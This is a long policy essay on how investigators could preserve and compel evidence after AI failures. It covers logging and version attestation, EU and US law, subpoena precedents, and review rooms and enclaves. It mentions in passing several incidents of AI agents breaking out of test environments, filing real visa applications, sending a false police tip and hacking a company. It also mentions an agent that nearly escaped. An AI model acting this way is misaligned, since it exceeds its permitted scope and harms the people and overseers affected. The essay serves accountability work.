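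The weights are cheap to keep. A trillion-parameter model's weights are a trillion numbers, which at two bytes each take up two terabytes and fit on one ordinary hard drive. At an assumed price of two cents per gigabyte per month, storing a copy costs about $40 a month. A checkpoint from which the developer can resume training also contains the training algorithm's running averages and can be about seven times as large, but investigators don't need those averages to run the model.

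Logs take up far more space. A service that handles a billion requests a day, with ten kilobytes of text each, would generate ten terabytes of logs a day, as much as five copies of the model. Thirty days of logs would take up 300 terabytes. Six months would take up about 1,800 terabytes and cost about $36,000 a month to store at the same price, which a company of that size could afford.

Agents can greatly increase the volume, because their software typically sends the model the whole history again at every step. If a run has 200 steps and each adds eight kilobytes, the final history is 1.6 megabytes. Saving the full history at every step would take 8 × (1 + 2 + … + 200) kilobytes, or about 161 megabytes, roughly a hundred times as much. The developer can avoid this by saving only what each step adds, if it also records every point where the software shortened or summarised the history.

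### Proving which model ran

A matching hash proves that a file has not changed since someone computed the hash, but not that the developer was using that file to answer customers on the day of the incident. To address this, Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose model version attestation, a verifiable and timestamped link between a behaviour and the model version, configuration, retrieval state and serving context that produced it. They say the field still lacks this capability.

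One way to preserve evidence would be to create a signed receipt for every response. The receipt would contain the time, along with hashes of the weights, system prompt, settings, full input and output. In the adviser case, the firm runs the retrieval store, so it would have to supply and sign the part of the receipt covering that store.

Because the developer issues the receipt, the signature proves only that the developer made the claim, which could still be false. Several additions would make it harder for the developer to lie.

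The developer could publish the hash of each new model and configuration in a public log that allows additions but no edits. Organisations that issue security certificates for websites already use such logs. Because the developer would publish the hashes before anyone knew which receipts would matter, it could later blame the wrong version only if it had planned to do so when it published them.

Outsiders could also check receipts against the model. An investigator can load the weights identified in the receipt and compute how probable each word of the recorded output was, given the recorded input. If a substantially different model wrote the output, its words will usually look too improbable over a long enough sample. Rounding differences prevent an exact match, and the test might not detect a small update to the model. The investigator would need to run the model, but could do so on the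 developer's machines.

A third safeguard is to use chips that can measure the software loaded on them and sign the result with a key that the chip's owner cannot extract. This would make it harder for a developer to run one model and report another. But investigators would have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and someone independent would have to confirm that the measured software puts the right hashes in the receipts.

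Public commitments and spot checks are probably enough for most safety investigations, where the main danger is an honest mistake about versions. The hardware would be justified if investigators suspect deliberate substitution. Providers would still need to keep the weights. With attestation, the regulator in the adviser case would have known that the model had changed, but it could have tested the old model only if the provider still had it.

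### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act contains the most specific record-keeping duties, but they cover only systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring. It is unclear whether an assistant that recommends investments would be covered. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically over their lifetime. Article 18 requires the provider, usually the company that puts the system on the market under its name, to keep the technical documentation for ten years. Article 19 requires it to keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law, such as data protection law, sets a different period. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers, who must also inform the provider and the authorities of a serious incident.

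Article 73 of the EU AI Act comes closest to a rule on keeping a system intact for investigators. After a serious incident, a provider must inform the authorities before it investigates in a way that alters the system and could affect a later evaluation of the causes, but it does not need their permission.

The Act originally set these duties to begin on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Before relying on these articles, an investigating body should confirm that they already apply to the system in question.

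Six months is much better than 30 days, but it would not always be enough. When Anthropic's staff found the January 2026 break-in in August, its logs would already have been older than the required minimum. Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out that the Act also does not define a concrete mechanism for model version attestation, so a provider could keep every required log and still leave doubt about which model version produced them.

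US state laws have a larger gap. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) argues that California, New York and Illinois require frontier developers to report certain safety incidents, but do not specify what investigation must follow or what evidence the developer must keep. If so, a developer could report an incident on time, let its logs expire on schedule and still comply with all three laws. Illinois also requires an annual independent audit, which might improve record-keeping, but a log kept for only 30 days would no longer cover an incident that happened ten months before the audit.

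The fifth practice in the federal guidance is "Collect, Retain, and Analyze Evidence". According to Hoefer, the guidance calls for tamper-resistant logs, reconstruction of what agents did and root-cause analysis. But the practices are voluntary. NIST, NSA and CISA wrote them mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, although they may also apply to deployers.

Another limit is that the definition of a control incident leaves out actions that an attacker directed, for example through a prompt injection or a planted backdoor, so the financial adviser's poisoned training might not count. But on the first day nobody knows whether there was an attacker, and the logs are the best way to find out, so a developer should preserve the evidence before it decides what kind of incident it has. More detailed guidance may come later. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management*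 (2026), which uses the US government's new term "super intelligence" (SI) for AI, lists evidence collection and an update of NIST's general incident-response guidelines among the areas for future work.

The strongest federal pressure to keep records may now come from prosecutors. On 3 December 2026 the Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance for evaluating compliance programmes at companies that develop, deploy or use AI. Robinson reports that prosecutors should ask whether a company's records "permit a reliable account" of people's instructions and decisions and of what the system did. They should also consider whether independent staff could reconstruct an agent's actions across several systems, and whether the company could preserve evidence once an investigation began. The guidance creates no new legal duties and doesn't require any particular way of keeping records. *DOJ issues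 guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the department will not act as a "general regulator" of AI. Still, companies that might want prosecutors to give them credit for their compliance programmes now have a reason to keep better logs.

### Privacy and cost

People tell AI systems about their illnesses, debts and legal troubles. The longer a developer keeps those conversations, the more hackers can steal and litigants can demand, as the court orders over ChatGPT logs have shown. European data protection law also bars companies from keeping personal data longer than necessary. Robinson leaves open how prosecutors will judge companies that chose short retention to comply with privacy laws. Companies can afford the disk space, but they also have to secure the logs, control who reads them and search them when someone asks for records.

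The usual reply to the privacy objection is that developers can keep data briefly by default and longer after an incident. Once somebody reports a failure, the developer suspends deletion for the affected accounts and model versions, and everyone else's conversations expire as before. This answers most of the objection, but it preserves the evidence only if somebody notices the failure before the default period ends. For the Philadelphia tip, that period would have had to be at least 72 days.

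The default retention period could instead depend on what the record contains and what the system can do. Timestamps, version identifiers, tool names and hashes are usually less sensitive than conversations and take up little space, so a developer could keep them for years. A hash of a deleted conversation would let an investigator check whether a user's saved copy was genuine. The developer could delete full transcripts of ordinary chats after 30 days, but might keep those of agents that can move money or submit forms for a year.

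Privacy is a much weaker objection to keeping records of a developer's own tests. The break-ins, the police tip and the visa applications happened in Anthropic's tests, where there were few or no customer conversations to protect. The test transcripts can still contain sensitive material, such as the leaked credentials that Claude Mythos 5 used, but that is a reason to restrict access to the transcripts rather than delete them early.

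Extending retention after an incident preserves nothing when a customer has a zero-retention contract, because the developer has no records to keep. A customer with such a contract should keep its own log, encrypted if necessary, if it gives an agent the power to act. This is consistent with Justice Department guidance, under which prosecutors are to ask whether zero retention was reasonable given the risks and whether the company kept other evidence.

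## What can an investigating body force a developer to hand over?

If a developer keeps logs but refuses to share them, an investigating body has to rely on compelled production, in which a legal order such as a subpoena requires the developer to hand over evidence. US safety boards have issued such orders for decades, and some companies have fought them in court, which provides evidence of how well the orders work. Investigators have much less power under AI law, because most current rules require developers to report incidents and only a few let anyone demand the evidence behind a report.

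### How an order works

The NTSB can look for evidence itself or order people to produce it. Under the U.S. Code's *Inspections and autopsies*, NTSB staff who show their credentials and a written notice may enter property where a transport accident happened or where the wreckage lies, and "do anything necessary to conduct an investigation". During reasonable hours, they may also inspect any related process, control, facility or record, including electronic records.

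The U.S. Code's *Title 49* also lets the board subpoena witnesses and evidence from anywhere in the United States. The board's chairman or a delegate signs the subpoena without needing a judge's approval. But the board cannot punish anyone who ignores a subpoena. It has to sue in a federal district court for an order to comply, and the court can punish the company for contempt only if the company disobeys that order.

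Much of the process happens between lawyers. The agency sends numbered requests, the company hands over what it agrees to provide, and the two sides argue about the rest. The company may object that the agency has no authority over the event, that the material is irrelevant, that the request is too burdensome, or that the law protects the material, as it does confidential legal advice. If they cannot agree, the agency has to decide whether the withheld documents are worth a lawsuit.

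The legal test for enforcing a subpoena favours the agency. In *United States v. Transocean Deepwater Drilling, Incorporated*, Judge Reavley (2014) explained that courts will generally enforce an investigative subpoena that is within the agency's statutory authority, seeks reasonably relevant information and is not unreasonably broad or burdensome. The government has a "minimal" burden to make an initial case, which the company then has to answer.

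### Two companies that refused

Reavley's ruling arose from the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 20 April 2010, when a blowout and explosion on the drilling rig killed eleven people in the Gulf of Mexico. The US Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that Congress modelled on the NTSB, sent the rig's owner, Transocean, five subpoenas for written answers and records, including documents from the company's internal investigation. Transocean did not fully comply, arguing that the board had no authority to investigate the disaster.

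The board investigates releases of hazardous substances into the air from a "stationary source", and Transocean argued that a rig that could move under its own power was not stationary. Transocean also cited a rule that bars the board from investigating marine oil spills when the NTSB is authorised to do so. Reavley rejected both arguments. The rig used its thrusters to stay in one place and had been at the well for about two months, so the drilling installation as a whole was stationary. And the board was investigating the gas escape and explosion, which came before the oil spill.

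The board served the subpoenas in 2010 and 2011, and a district court ordered Transocean to comply in March 2013, according to *Statement from Chairperson Rafael Moure-Eraso* (Moure-Eraso, 2014). Transocean asked the appeal court to suspend that order while it appealed. *Transocean ordered to turn over subpoenaed documents to CSB* (ISHN, 2013) reported that the court refused in July 2013, after the company had resisted the subpoenas for nearly three years.

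ExxonMobil accepted the board's authority but disputed the relevance of some of its requests. In February 2015, an explosion at the company's refinery in Torrance, California, injured four workers and threw a 40-ton piece of debris about 100 feet. It landed within five feet of a tank of modified hydrofluoric acid, which is highly corrosive and would have been toxic if released. The board issued seven subpoenas containing 380 requests. According to the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Exxon Mobil Corporation* (2019), the company produced 65 witnesses and nearly 137,000 pages but refused 56 of the requests.

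The government went to court in May 2017. In *U.S. v. Exxon Mobil Oil Corp* (2017), a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California enforced 29 of the disputed requests in full and one in part. The ruling let ExxonMobil withhold documents about the part of the refinery that used the acid, LAist reported. The board appealed on five requests, including those for 15 years of risk assessments for that unit and studies of how well the modified acid resisted forming a vapour cloud.

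ExxonMobil argued that these documents were irrelevant to the accident because no acid had escaped. The Ninth Circuit disagreed and ordered enforcement of all five requests. Congress had told the board to investigate the "facts, conditions, and circumstances" of a release as well as its cause, and two tanks of toxic acid beside the landing site were among those circumstances.

| | Transocean | ExxonMobil |
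|---|---|---|
| Accident | 20 April 2010 | 18 February 2015 |
| Main objection | The board had no authority | The documents were irrelevant |
| District court ruling | March 2013, for the board | November 2017, mixed |
| Appeal ruling | 18 September 2014, for the board | 9 December 2019, for the board |
| Time from accident to appeal ruling | Almost 4 years 5 months | Almost 4 years 10 months |

The board won both appeals, but the second ruling, which entitled it to the acid documents, came more than two and a half years after it had published its final report on Torrance in May 2017. ExxonMobil had complied with 324 of the 380 requests without a court order. The threat of a subpoena probably gets investigators most of what they ask for, though the requests a company fights may be for the material that would embarrass it most.

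AI developers could easily adapt both arguments. A developer could say that its model was not a "frontier model" as the law defines it, or that an event was not an "incident". It could also refuse to produce records of similar runs by arguing that those runs did not cause the failure. After the Mythos 5 break-in, the developer could have used that argument to withhold records of the January break-in from an investigator. A legislature that wants to prevent this should authorise investigators to examine the circumstances of a failure as well as its cause.

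The Ninth Circuit also said that the board may study potential releases but cannot use subpoenas to do so. It could demand the acid documents only because an actual release had occurred next door. An AI investigator with the same powers could not compel evidence about an agent that almost escaped its test environment, unless the statute counted the near miss as an incident.

### What European regulators can demand

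The EU's AI Act gives regulators more access to evidence than any other general AI law, with different rules for high-risk systems and for general-purpose models.

For high-risk systems, Article 74 gives the national authorities that police product safety full access to the provider's documentation and its training, validation and testing data sets. This access can be remote, but it must be relevant and limited to what they need. Under Article 21, they can also ask for the system's automatic logs. An authority can get source code only by making a reasoned request. It must show that it needs the code to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and that tests and checks based on the provider's data and documentation have been exhausted or proved insufficient.

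Article 74 makes source code a last resort, which is reasonable. But an investigator of a language model usually needs the weights, prompts and training records more than the code, and the article does not mention weights. An authority would presumably have to rely on its broader product-safety powers to run the exact model after an accident. These powers also depend on when the high-risk rules take effect, which the Commission proposed to delay.

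The European Commission oversees general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, through its AI Office. Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission request the documentation that the Act requires developers to keep, along with any further information it needs to assess compliance. In its request, the Commission must state the legal basis and purpose, specify the information it wants, set a deadline, and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The AI Office can talk to the developer first, which may help it work out what to ask for.

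Article 92 goes further and lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself. It can do this if the information from an Article 91 request is not enough to assess compliance, or if it wants to investigate systemic risks across the EU, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. It must first consult the board of member states' representatives. The Commission can then request access to the model through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". This wording is broad, so the Commission could probably ask to run an unreleased version or inspect activations, but a developer might contest such a request.

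The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. They would have helped in some of the cases described earlier. After GPT-4o became sycophantic, for example, the AI Office could have asked OpenAI for the list of training changes and then asked to test the old and new versions side by side.

Article 91 is about compliance, however, and a safety investigator wants to know the cause. A developer may have complied with every rule even though its model filed visa applications. It could then argue that questions about the model's motives for using the real form go beyond what the Commission needs to assess compliance. Article 92's reference to systemic risk gives the Commission a second route, but twenty unprocessed applications might not meet that standard. The Act also exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions.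 Like Transocean, a developer could challenge the investigator's jurisdiction, in this case by arguing that a sealed exercise that accidentally reaches the internet is not real-world testing.

### Britain's inspectors for self-driving vehicles

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 comes closer to a safety board for AI, although only for vehicles. It provides for statutory inspectors to investigate incidents involving authorised self-driving vehicles, in order to identify and reduce risks rather than establish blame or liability. The inspectors have powers to enter premises and demand information. If a self-driving car swerved into a cyclist, they could seek the driving software's records from the company responsible for the vehicle, even if nobody suspected the company of breaking the law.

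Nobody yet knows how well this will work. The government planned to implement the whole scheme in the second half of 2027, and courts have not had to decide how far the inspectors may go in examining a neural network. The scheme also depends on companies needing authorisation before they can put a self-driving vehicle on British roads, so the government knows which company to ask and can attach conditions in advance. General-purpose AI has no such requirement. If the false tip to the Philadelphia police had happened in Britain, no equivalent inspector could have investigated it.

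### Reports without investigators in the American states

California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The 15-day report could fit on one page. It must include the date, the reason the event qualifies, a short and plain description of it, and whether it involved the company's internal use of the model.

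New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. Illinois's SB 315 also requires incident reports, and adds annual audits. LaRoche's comparison of the three laws found that none specifies what investigation must follow a report. They also don't create an accident investigator with the power to demand transcripts from a developer.

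The attorneys general of California and New York still have general powers to subpoena companies that they suspect of breaking state law, and they can enforce the new AI laws in court. But an attorney general who used those powers would be investigating whether the developer reported on time and told the truth. That investigation may uncover useful evidence about the failure, but it may also end in a settlement in which the company admits nothing and the evidence is not made public. If the developer reported promptly and honestly, the attorney general may have no suspected breach to investigate.

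### The federal position

Some federal bodies can already compel AI companies to answer questions. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, can order companies to file special reports under section 6(b) of its founding statute, even if it doesn't suspect them of anything. In September 2025 it sent such orders to seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI, about chatbots that act as companions. Congressional committees can issue subpoenas. Neither has the job of explaining individual AI failures, and a committee can lose interest in a subject after an election.

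The White House has relied on demands. Its Super Intelligence Force called for prompt disclosure after the visa applications. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the force has since given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. A developer that needs the administration's goodwill to release its next model will probably comply. But a court cannot enforce a press statement if a developer refuses to give an investigator a document, and a later administration can drop the policy.

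Congress has considered several ways to put evidence powers into law. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require a frontier developer to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having reason to believe one had occurred. As in California, the report could be very short, with only the date, why the event qualified, whether it involved internal use, and anything else later regulations required.

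The bill would give the official who received these reports, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, no power to subpoena the evidence. For the largest developers there is an indirect route:

1. After an incident, the Under Secretary orders the developer to obtain a special assessment from a licensed verification organisation.
2. The developer has to give that organisation prompt access to unredacted records, staff and systems that it reasonably needs.
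3. The organisation describes any important limits on its access in its report.
4. The Under Secretary and the Attorney General can then request the full report and its supporting materials.

This could produce a lot of evidence, and a developer that blocked access would face daily fines. But the assessment concerns whether the company manages catastrophic risks adequately, so the cause of a particular failure could get little attention. The assessment would also apply only to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Smaller developers with at least $1 billion in AI spending would need an annual audit, and the smallest would only have to report. Another part of the bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary would have to state the facts behind the decision,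 but the bill provides no direct way to collect them.

The bill's definitions would also make litigation likely. The bill does not define "loss of control" of a frontier model, which it counts as a critical safety incident. Anthropic could argue, for example, that in the Mythos 5 break-in it lost control of the test environment rather than the model.

The original version of HB9925 would have stopped states from making developers give outside assessors access to weights, training data or source code to check how the developers manage catastrophic risks. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists that version as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Representative Lori Trahan has since introduced a revised version that leaves stronger state laws in place. Two rival bills appeared at about the same time. Senator Mark Warner had already proposed a different approach, which PolicyRisk's *Secure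 A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026) summarises. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists a bill that would help copyright owners.

| Bill | Status in early December 2026 | What it would add to the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Democratic bill in the House | Assessments by independent verification organisations |
| SAFE AI Act | Bipartisan discussion draft in the House | Government evaluators inside AI companies, testing models before internal or external use |
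| MONITOR Act | Democratic bill in the Senate | Independent verification and a licence before release |
| Secure A.I. Development Act | Senate bill, introduced in July | Weights and runtime details for the National Security Agency 21 days before release |
| TRAIN Act | Introduced in both chambers | Administrative subpoenas to help copyright owners obtain records of training |

Evaluators who already worked inside a company would know its systems before anything went wrong, which could save an investigator months. But Hashim and colleagues point out that most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not take effect for 18 months. Under Warner's bill, the government would already have the weights on the day of an accident. It would still lack the deployment logs and training records, and it would need proof that its copy matched the version that failed. The bill's deadline also depends on the model's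 release, so the agency might never have received a model that failed in internal tests.

The TRAIN Act would let a novelist use a subpoena if she suspected that a developer had trained on her books. Oddly, the July FRONTIER text would not give the official in charge of AI safety incidents that power.

The Senate has made little progress. In September 2026, opponents blocked a bill to create an AI Safety Board. Senators were also discussing that month whether to let the commerce secretary request proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, as Reuters reported in *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Proof of a company's precautions would give an accident investigator useful background, but the investigator would still need the logs. The bipartisan talks had stalled by the end of the month, according to Everett and Gold's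 *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026).

### The ChatGPT logs

The clearest test of whether a court will make an AI developer hand over users' conversations comes from a copyright dispute. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for training its models on the newspaper's articles without permission, and other publishers brought similar claims. They wanted ChatGPT's logs as evidence of how often it reproduced their work. In a US civil case, each side can demand relevant evidence from the other in a stage called discovery, and a judge settles disputes over those demands.

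The first dispute was about deletion. On 13 May 2025, magistrate judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all output logs it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had deleted themselves. The publishers argued that people who used ChatGPT to get around a paywall might be especially likely to delete their chats. OpenAI objected that the order was based on speculation and forced it to break its privacy promises to users. A user who tried to join the case called the order mass surveillance, but Wang did not let him intervene. The order did not cover customers of ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu, the plans for large organisations and universities, or API customers with zero-retention agreements. District judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June, and OpenAI's duty to keep new logs ended on 26 September.

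The parties next disputed which conversations OpenAI had to hand over. The publishers had asked for 120 million, and OpenAI had offered a random sample of 20 million from the tens of billions it held. OpenAI later proposed to search the sample itself and produce only the conversations that involved the publishers' work. In November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample after removing identifying details. She refused to reconsider in December, and Stein upheld her order on 5 January 2026.

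OpenAI had serious arguments against handing over the conversations. It said that more than 99.99% of them had nothing to do with the case, and that a whole conversation reveals much more than a single question and answer. Removing names does not always hide a user's identity when the user has described an unusual illness or a dispute with a particular employer. Users had also never agreed to let a newspaper's lawyers read their chats.

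The publishers replied that they would see only anonymised text, and that a court order restricted who could read it and how they could use it. They also needed conversations that contained none of their articles. OpenAI had accused the Times of manipulating ChatGPT into reproducing articles, and ordinary users' chats would show whether it did so without manipulation. Those chats were also relevant to OpenAI's defence that its use of the articles was fair. Wang and Stein accepted that users had privacy interests, but found that the smaller sample, the anonymisation and the restrictions protected them well enough. Stein also distinguished the logs from secretly recorded phone calls, because users had chosen to send their messages to OpenAI.

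The rulings are mostly encouraging for an investigating body. OpenAI could not withhold the logs on privacy grounds, and a court ordered it to produce a large number of them before anyone had identified which conversations mattered. But Stein's ruling came just over two years after the lawsuit began. The publishers also had lawyers and money that a small safety agency might not have. And because the discovery rules that helped them apply to lawsuits, a safety agency would need its own statute.

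The sample itself would usually be wrong for an accident. A random sample is a good way to estimate how often a chatbot copies articles, but investigators are often looking for a handful of events. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and knew of four break-ins. If each break-in appeared in one of those transcripts, a random sample of 20 million would have had this chance of including at least one:

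1 − (1 − 20/481)⁴ ≈ 16%

An accident investigator should therefore ask for a targeted search, which is much better for privacy because it can mean reading a few hundred conversations instead of millions. But if the developer chooses the search terms, it can leave out the most damaging transcripts, by accident or on purpose. The publishers faced the same risk when OpenAI offered to filter the sample itself. One solution is for the investigators to write the search and the developer to run it, with a random sample of the rejected transcripts to check what the search missed.

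### Where legal orders fall short

Delay is the most obvious problem. A chemical plant changes slowly, so the ExxonMobil documents were still informative after four years. In that time, an AI developer may have replaced its model several times, and the staff who trained the original may have moved to a competitor. An early preservation order can save the files, but the public goes on using related models during the legal dispute. A statute could reduce the delay by setting a short deadline for objections and requiring the developer to comply while it appeals, as Transocean had to do after it failed to get the order against it suspended.

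Investigating bodies also have little power over some foreign developers. The NTSB can summon evidence from any place in the United States, but that is little help if the training records are in China. In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority asked the Chinese developer DeepSeek how it handled personal data. The companies behind DeepSeek answered that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The authority then ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data, but this did not get it the information it had asked for. The EU's AI Act tries to address this problem by requiring most foreign developers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative in the EU, whom the AI Office can ask for documents. If a developer has published its model's weights, investigators can download them without its help, but they will still lack the training records.

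Legal privilege protects confidential communications between a company and its lawyers, and in the United States it can also protect work that a company prepares because it expects to be sued. A developer might therefore have its lawyers direct the internal investigation of an accident and then refuse to hand over the findings, though courts do not always allow this. After a hacker stole data from Capital One in 2019, the bank tried to withhold a security firm's report on the breach. A court ordered the bank to give the report to the customers who were suing, because it would have commissioned a similar report even without the lawsuits.

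Privilege also does not cover the underlying facts, so a transcript doesn't become privileged just because a lawyer has read it. Investigators should therefore ask for the original logs and any routine engineering review, and should expect the developer to resist handing over its lawyers' own analysis. In EU competition cases, privilege does not cover a company's communications with its in-house lawyers. If the same rule applies to requests under the AI Act, the Commission may be able to see documents that an American agency cannot.

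Trade secrets are a weaker ground for refusal than companies sometimes suggest. US courts recognise no absolute privilege for them, and disputes are usually about who may see the material. The U.S. Code allows the NTSB to disclose a trade secret only to other federal agencies, to the relevant congressional committees, in court under an order that keeps it confidential, or to the public when health and safety require it. Before disclosing it to the public, the NTSB must notify the people concerned and let them comment. The AI Act also binds regulators to confidentiality. Developers have a stronger argument about security, because an agency that took a copy of a frontier model's weights would become a target for spies, and a promise of confidentiality would not keep them out. Developers can reasonably ask investigators to inspect the weights where they are already stored, but this risk does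 not justify refusing inspection altogether.

An order can also give investigators far more material than they can read. Anthropic's first filter selected 9.2 million transcripts, and a person who spent one minute on each would need about 77 working years. The investigating body would have to use AI, as Anthropic did, which would be awkward if the only model good enough came from the company under investigation.

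Even a manageable set of files can mislead someone who does not know how the company works. An outsider may not realise that a log records only the final prompt, or that two teams use the same name for different versions of a model. Subpoenas can partly solve this by compelling people to testify, as ExxonMobil's 65 witnesses did. But a witness under oath, with a lawyer present, will usually answer only the question asked, so an engineer who knows about a second set of logs may never mention it unless asked.

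Finally, subpoenas are designed to obtain evidence that already exists, but the best evidence about an AI failure often comes from new experiments. A demand for documents in July 2026 would not have produced Anthropic's September findings about Mythos 5, because the company had not yet rerun the model with altered evidence. US law lets the NTSB, which investigates air accidents, test an aircraft's engines and other parts. Article 92 of the AI Act is the nearest equivalent for AI. Without such a power, an investigating body can demand the results of any experiment the developer has already run, but must persuade the developer to run new ones.

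## How can investigators examine sensitive material without taking it away?

With secure on-site access, investigators work on premises or machines that the developer controls and take no copies away. They can read records and run new experiments there.

The strongest reason to leave the material in place is the risk of theft. Anyone who steals a model's weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards, and the developer cannot get the weights back. Stolen logs expose whatever users told the system. Trade secrets can leak even without a theft. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that evaluators who work for several AI companies could unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another.

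An outside body can become the weak point in security, as happened with the evaluator METR. METR (2026) reported that in March one of its researchers ran an AI-written app on a personal cloud server, and a flaw in the app silently switched off its login check. An attacker got an AI agent on the server to reveal an API key, which works like a password for software that uses a model. The attacker then used METR's account with an AI developer for three weeks, using about $600,000 worth of credits that the developer had given METR for free. METR was slow to notice because it often runs very large tests, and the key had no spending limit.

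In May METR accidentally let outsiders query a database that contained some output from sensitive models. Attackers who may have wanted access to frontier models probed the query tool, but METR found no sign that they discovered the bug that exposed the data.

The stolen key gave access only to public models, and METR believes that nobody reached sensitive information in either incident. But these were ordinary mistakes, and a body that held a frontier model's weights would probably attract more determined attackers. Outside testers can also make other harmful errors. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Willison, 2026) reports that Meta blamed the hack on a misconfiguration by its testing company, Irregular.

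### Four ways to look without copying

| Arrangement | Who controls the machine | Who sees the queries | What may leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review room, where investigators read files on an offline computer | The developer | The investigators, if the terms stop the developer from reading their searches | Notes, and excerpts that the developer has had a chance to contest |
| Research interface, which runs approved queries on the model | The developer | The developer, which approves them | Results of approved queries |
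| Sealed environment, where hardware isolates each side's material | The developer or a cloud company, but it cannot look inside | Only the investigators, if the hardware works | Results that both sides agreed to release |
| Private queries over logs | The developer or a neutral operator | Whoever runs them | Counts and averages |

Lawsuits over AI training have already produced detailed rules for review rooms. Gillotte and Nath's *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order Regarding Training Data and Source Code Inspection* (2025) records the rules that Anthropic and a group of authors suing it agreed on. Anthropic provides a computer without a network connection, a directory of the training data and basic analysis software. It installs other tools if the authors' side supplies them five days ahead and it does not object. Visitors cannot bring phones, cameras or drives. They may take notes but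 not copy data into them, and Anthropic may watch them only from outside the room, to prevent copying. To take an excerpt away, visitors save it in a special folder, and Anthropic has five business days to release it or object. A judge settles any remaining dispute.

Law360's *Order Lays Out Security Details For ChatGPT Discovery* (2024) reported that OpenAI had accepted a similar room and offline computer in another lawsuit brought by authors. Such rooms are suitable for examining training data, source code and the minutes of release meetings, but are less useful for experiments unless the computer is powerful enough to run the model. The Anthropic rules do not mention records of the investigators' searches, so a safety investigator should add a ban on the developer reading them. Even then, the developer could learn a lot from which tools and excerpts the investigators requested.

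With a research interface, investigators send a query to the developer's server, which runs it and returns the result. Charnock and colleagues describe this as a way to offer white-box tools while the weights stay on the developer's machines. After the visa applications, for example, an investigator could have sent a query to rerun the model repeatedly from the point where the practice form failed to load, and to record its activations each time.

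The results can also reveal secrets. Charnock and colleagues cite researchers who worked out details of a model's design from its log-probabilities, which show how likely the model considered each possible next word. A developer can therefore reasonably limit how many such numbers leave the server, but it should not be able to reject a query because the answer might embarrass it. Charnock and colleagues wrote that, as of January 2026, outside evaluators had not yet tried white-box access on a closed model, one whose weights the developer keeps private.

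Sealed environments keep each side's secrets from the other. They rely on secure enclaves, which Google Research's *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* describes as protected slices of a computer's processor and memory. In August 2026 Google DeepMind (2026) announced a "double-blind" test of one of its models using this technology. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the testers, AVERI (an AI auditing organisation) and Singapore's AI Safety Institute, could not see the weights of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and Google DeepMind could not see their prompts or the model's responses. A 2024 trial with Anthropic used only public material, including the old model GPT-2.

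This was progress, but the testers only had to ask questions of a light model from an earlier generation. Replaying an agent's failure would be harder, because the enclave would also need the websites and tools that the agent used, or recordings of their responses. The enclaves also ran on Google's own cloud, so the testers depended on the hardware to keep Google out of them.

Private queries over logs give investigators totals without showing them anyone's conversations. In the ChatGPT copyright case, the court suggested that people who used the chatbot to get round paywalls might delete their chats, and asked for a way to test whether deleted chats differed from the rest. Under the Southern District of New York's *Proposed Order re Conversation Data Sampling* (2025), OpenAI would draw two random samples of five million records, one without deleted chats. It would anonymise them, search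 for agreed terms such as "paywall", and give the publishers only tables of hit counts.

Even a total can expose somebody if the group is small. A pilot described in the UK Government Digital Service's *Using privacy enhancing technologies to enable international data sharing* (2025) therefore added random noise to each total and hid any result below five. The noise met a standard called differential privacy, with a setting of ε = 1, so adding or removing one person's data can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, or about 2.7.

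These settings would hide many of the events that accident investigators look for. Suppose someone searched Anthropic's transcripts and the true count was four, the number of known break-ins. With the usual noise for a count at ε = 1, the chance that the system would hide the result is:

P(4 + noise < 5) = 1 − ½e⁻¹ ≈ 82%

A private query would return a true count of 40,000 almost unchanged, so investigators can use such queries to measure how common a failure is. But somebody still has to read the few transcripts that explain the failure, probably in a review room with the users' names removed.

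### Do the AL1 to AL3 levels fit an investigation?

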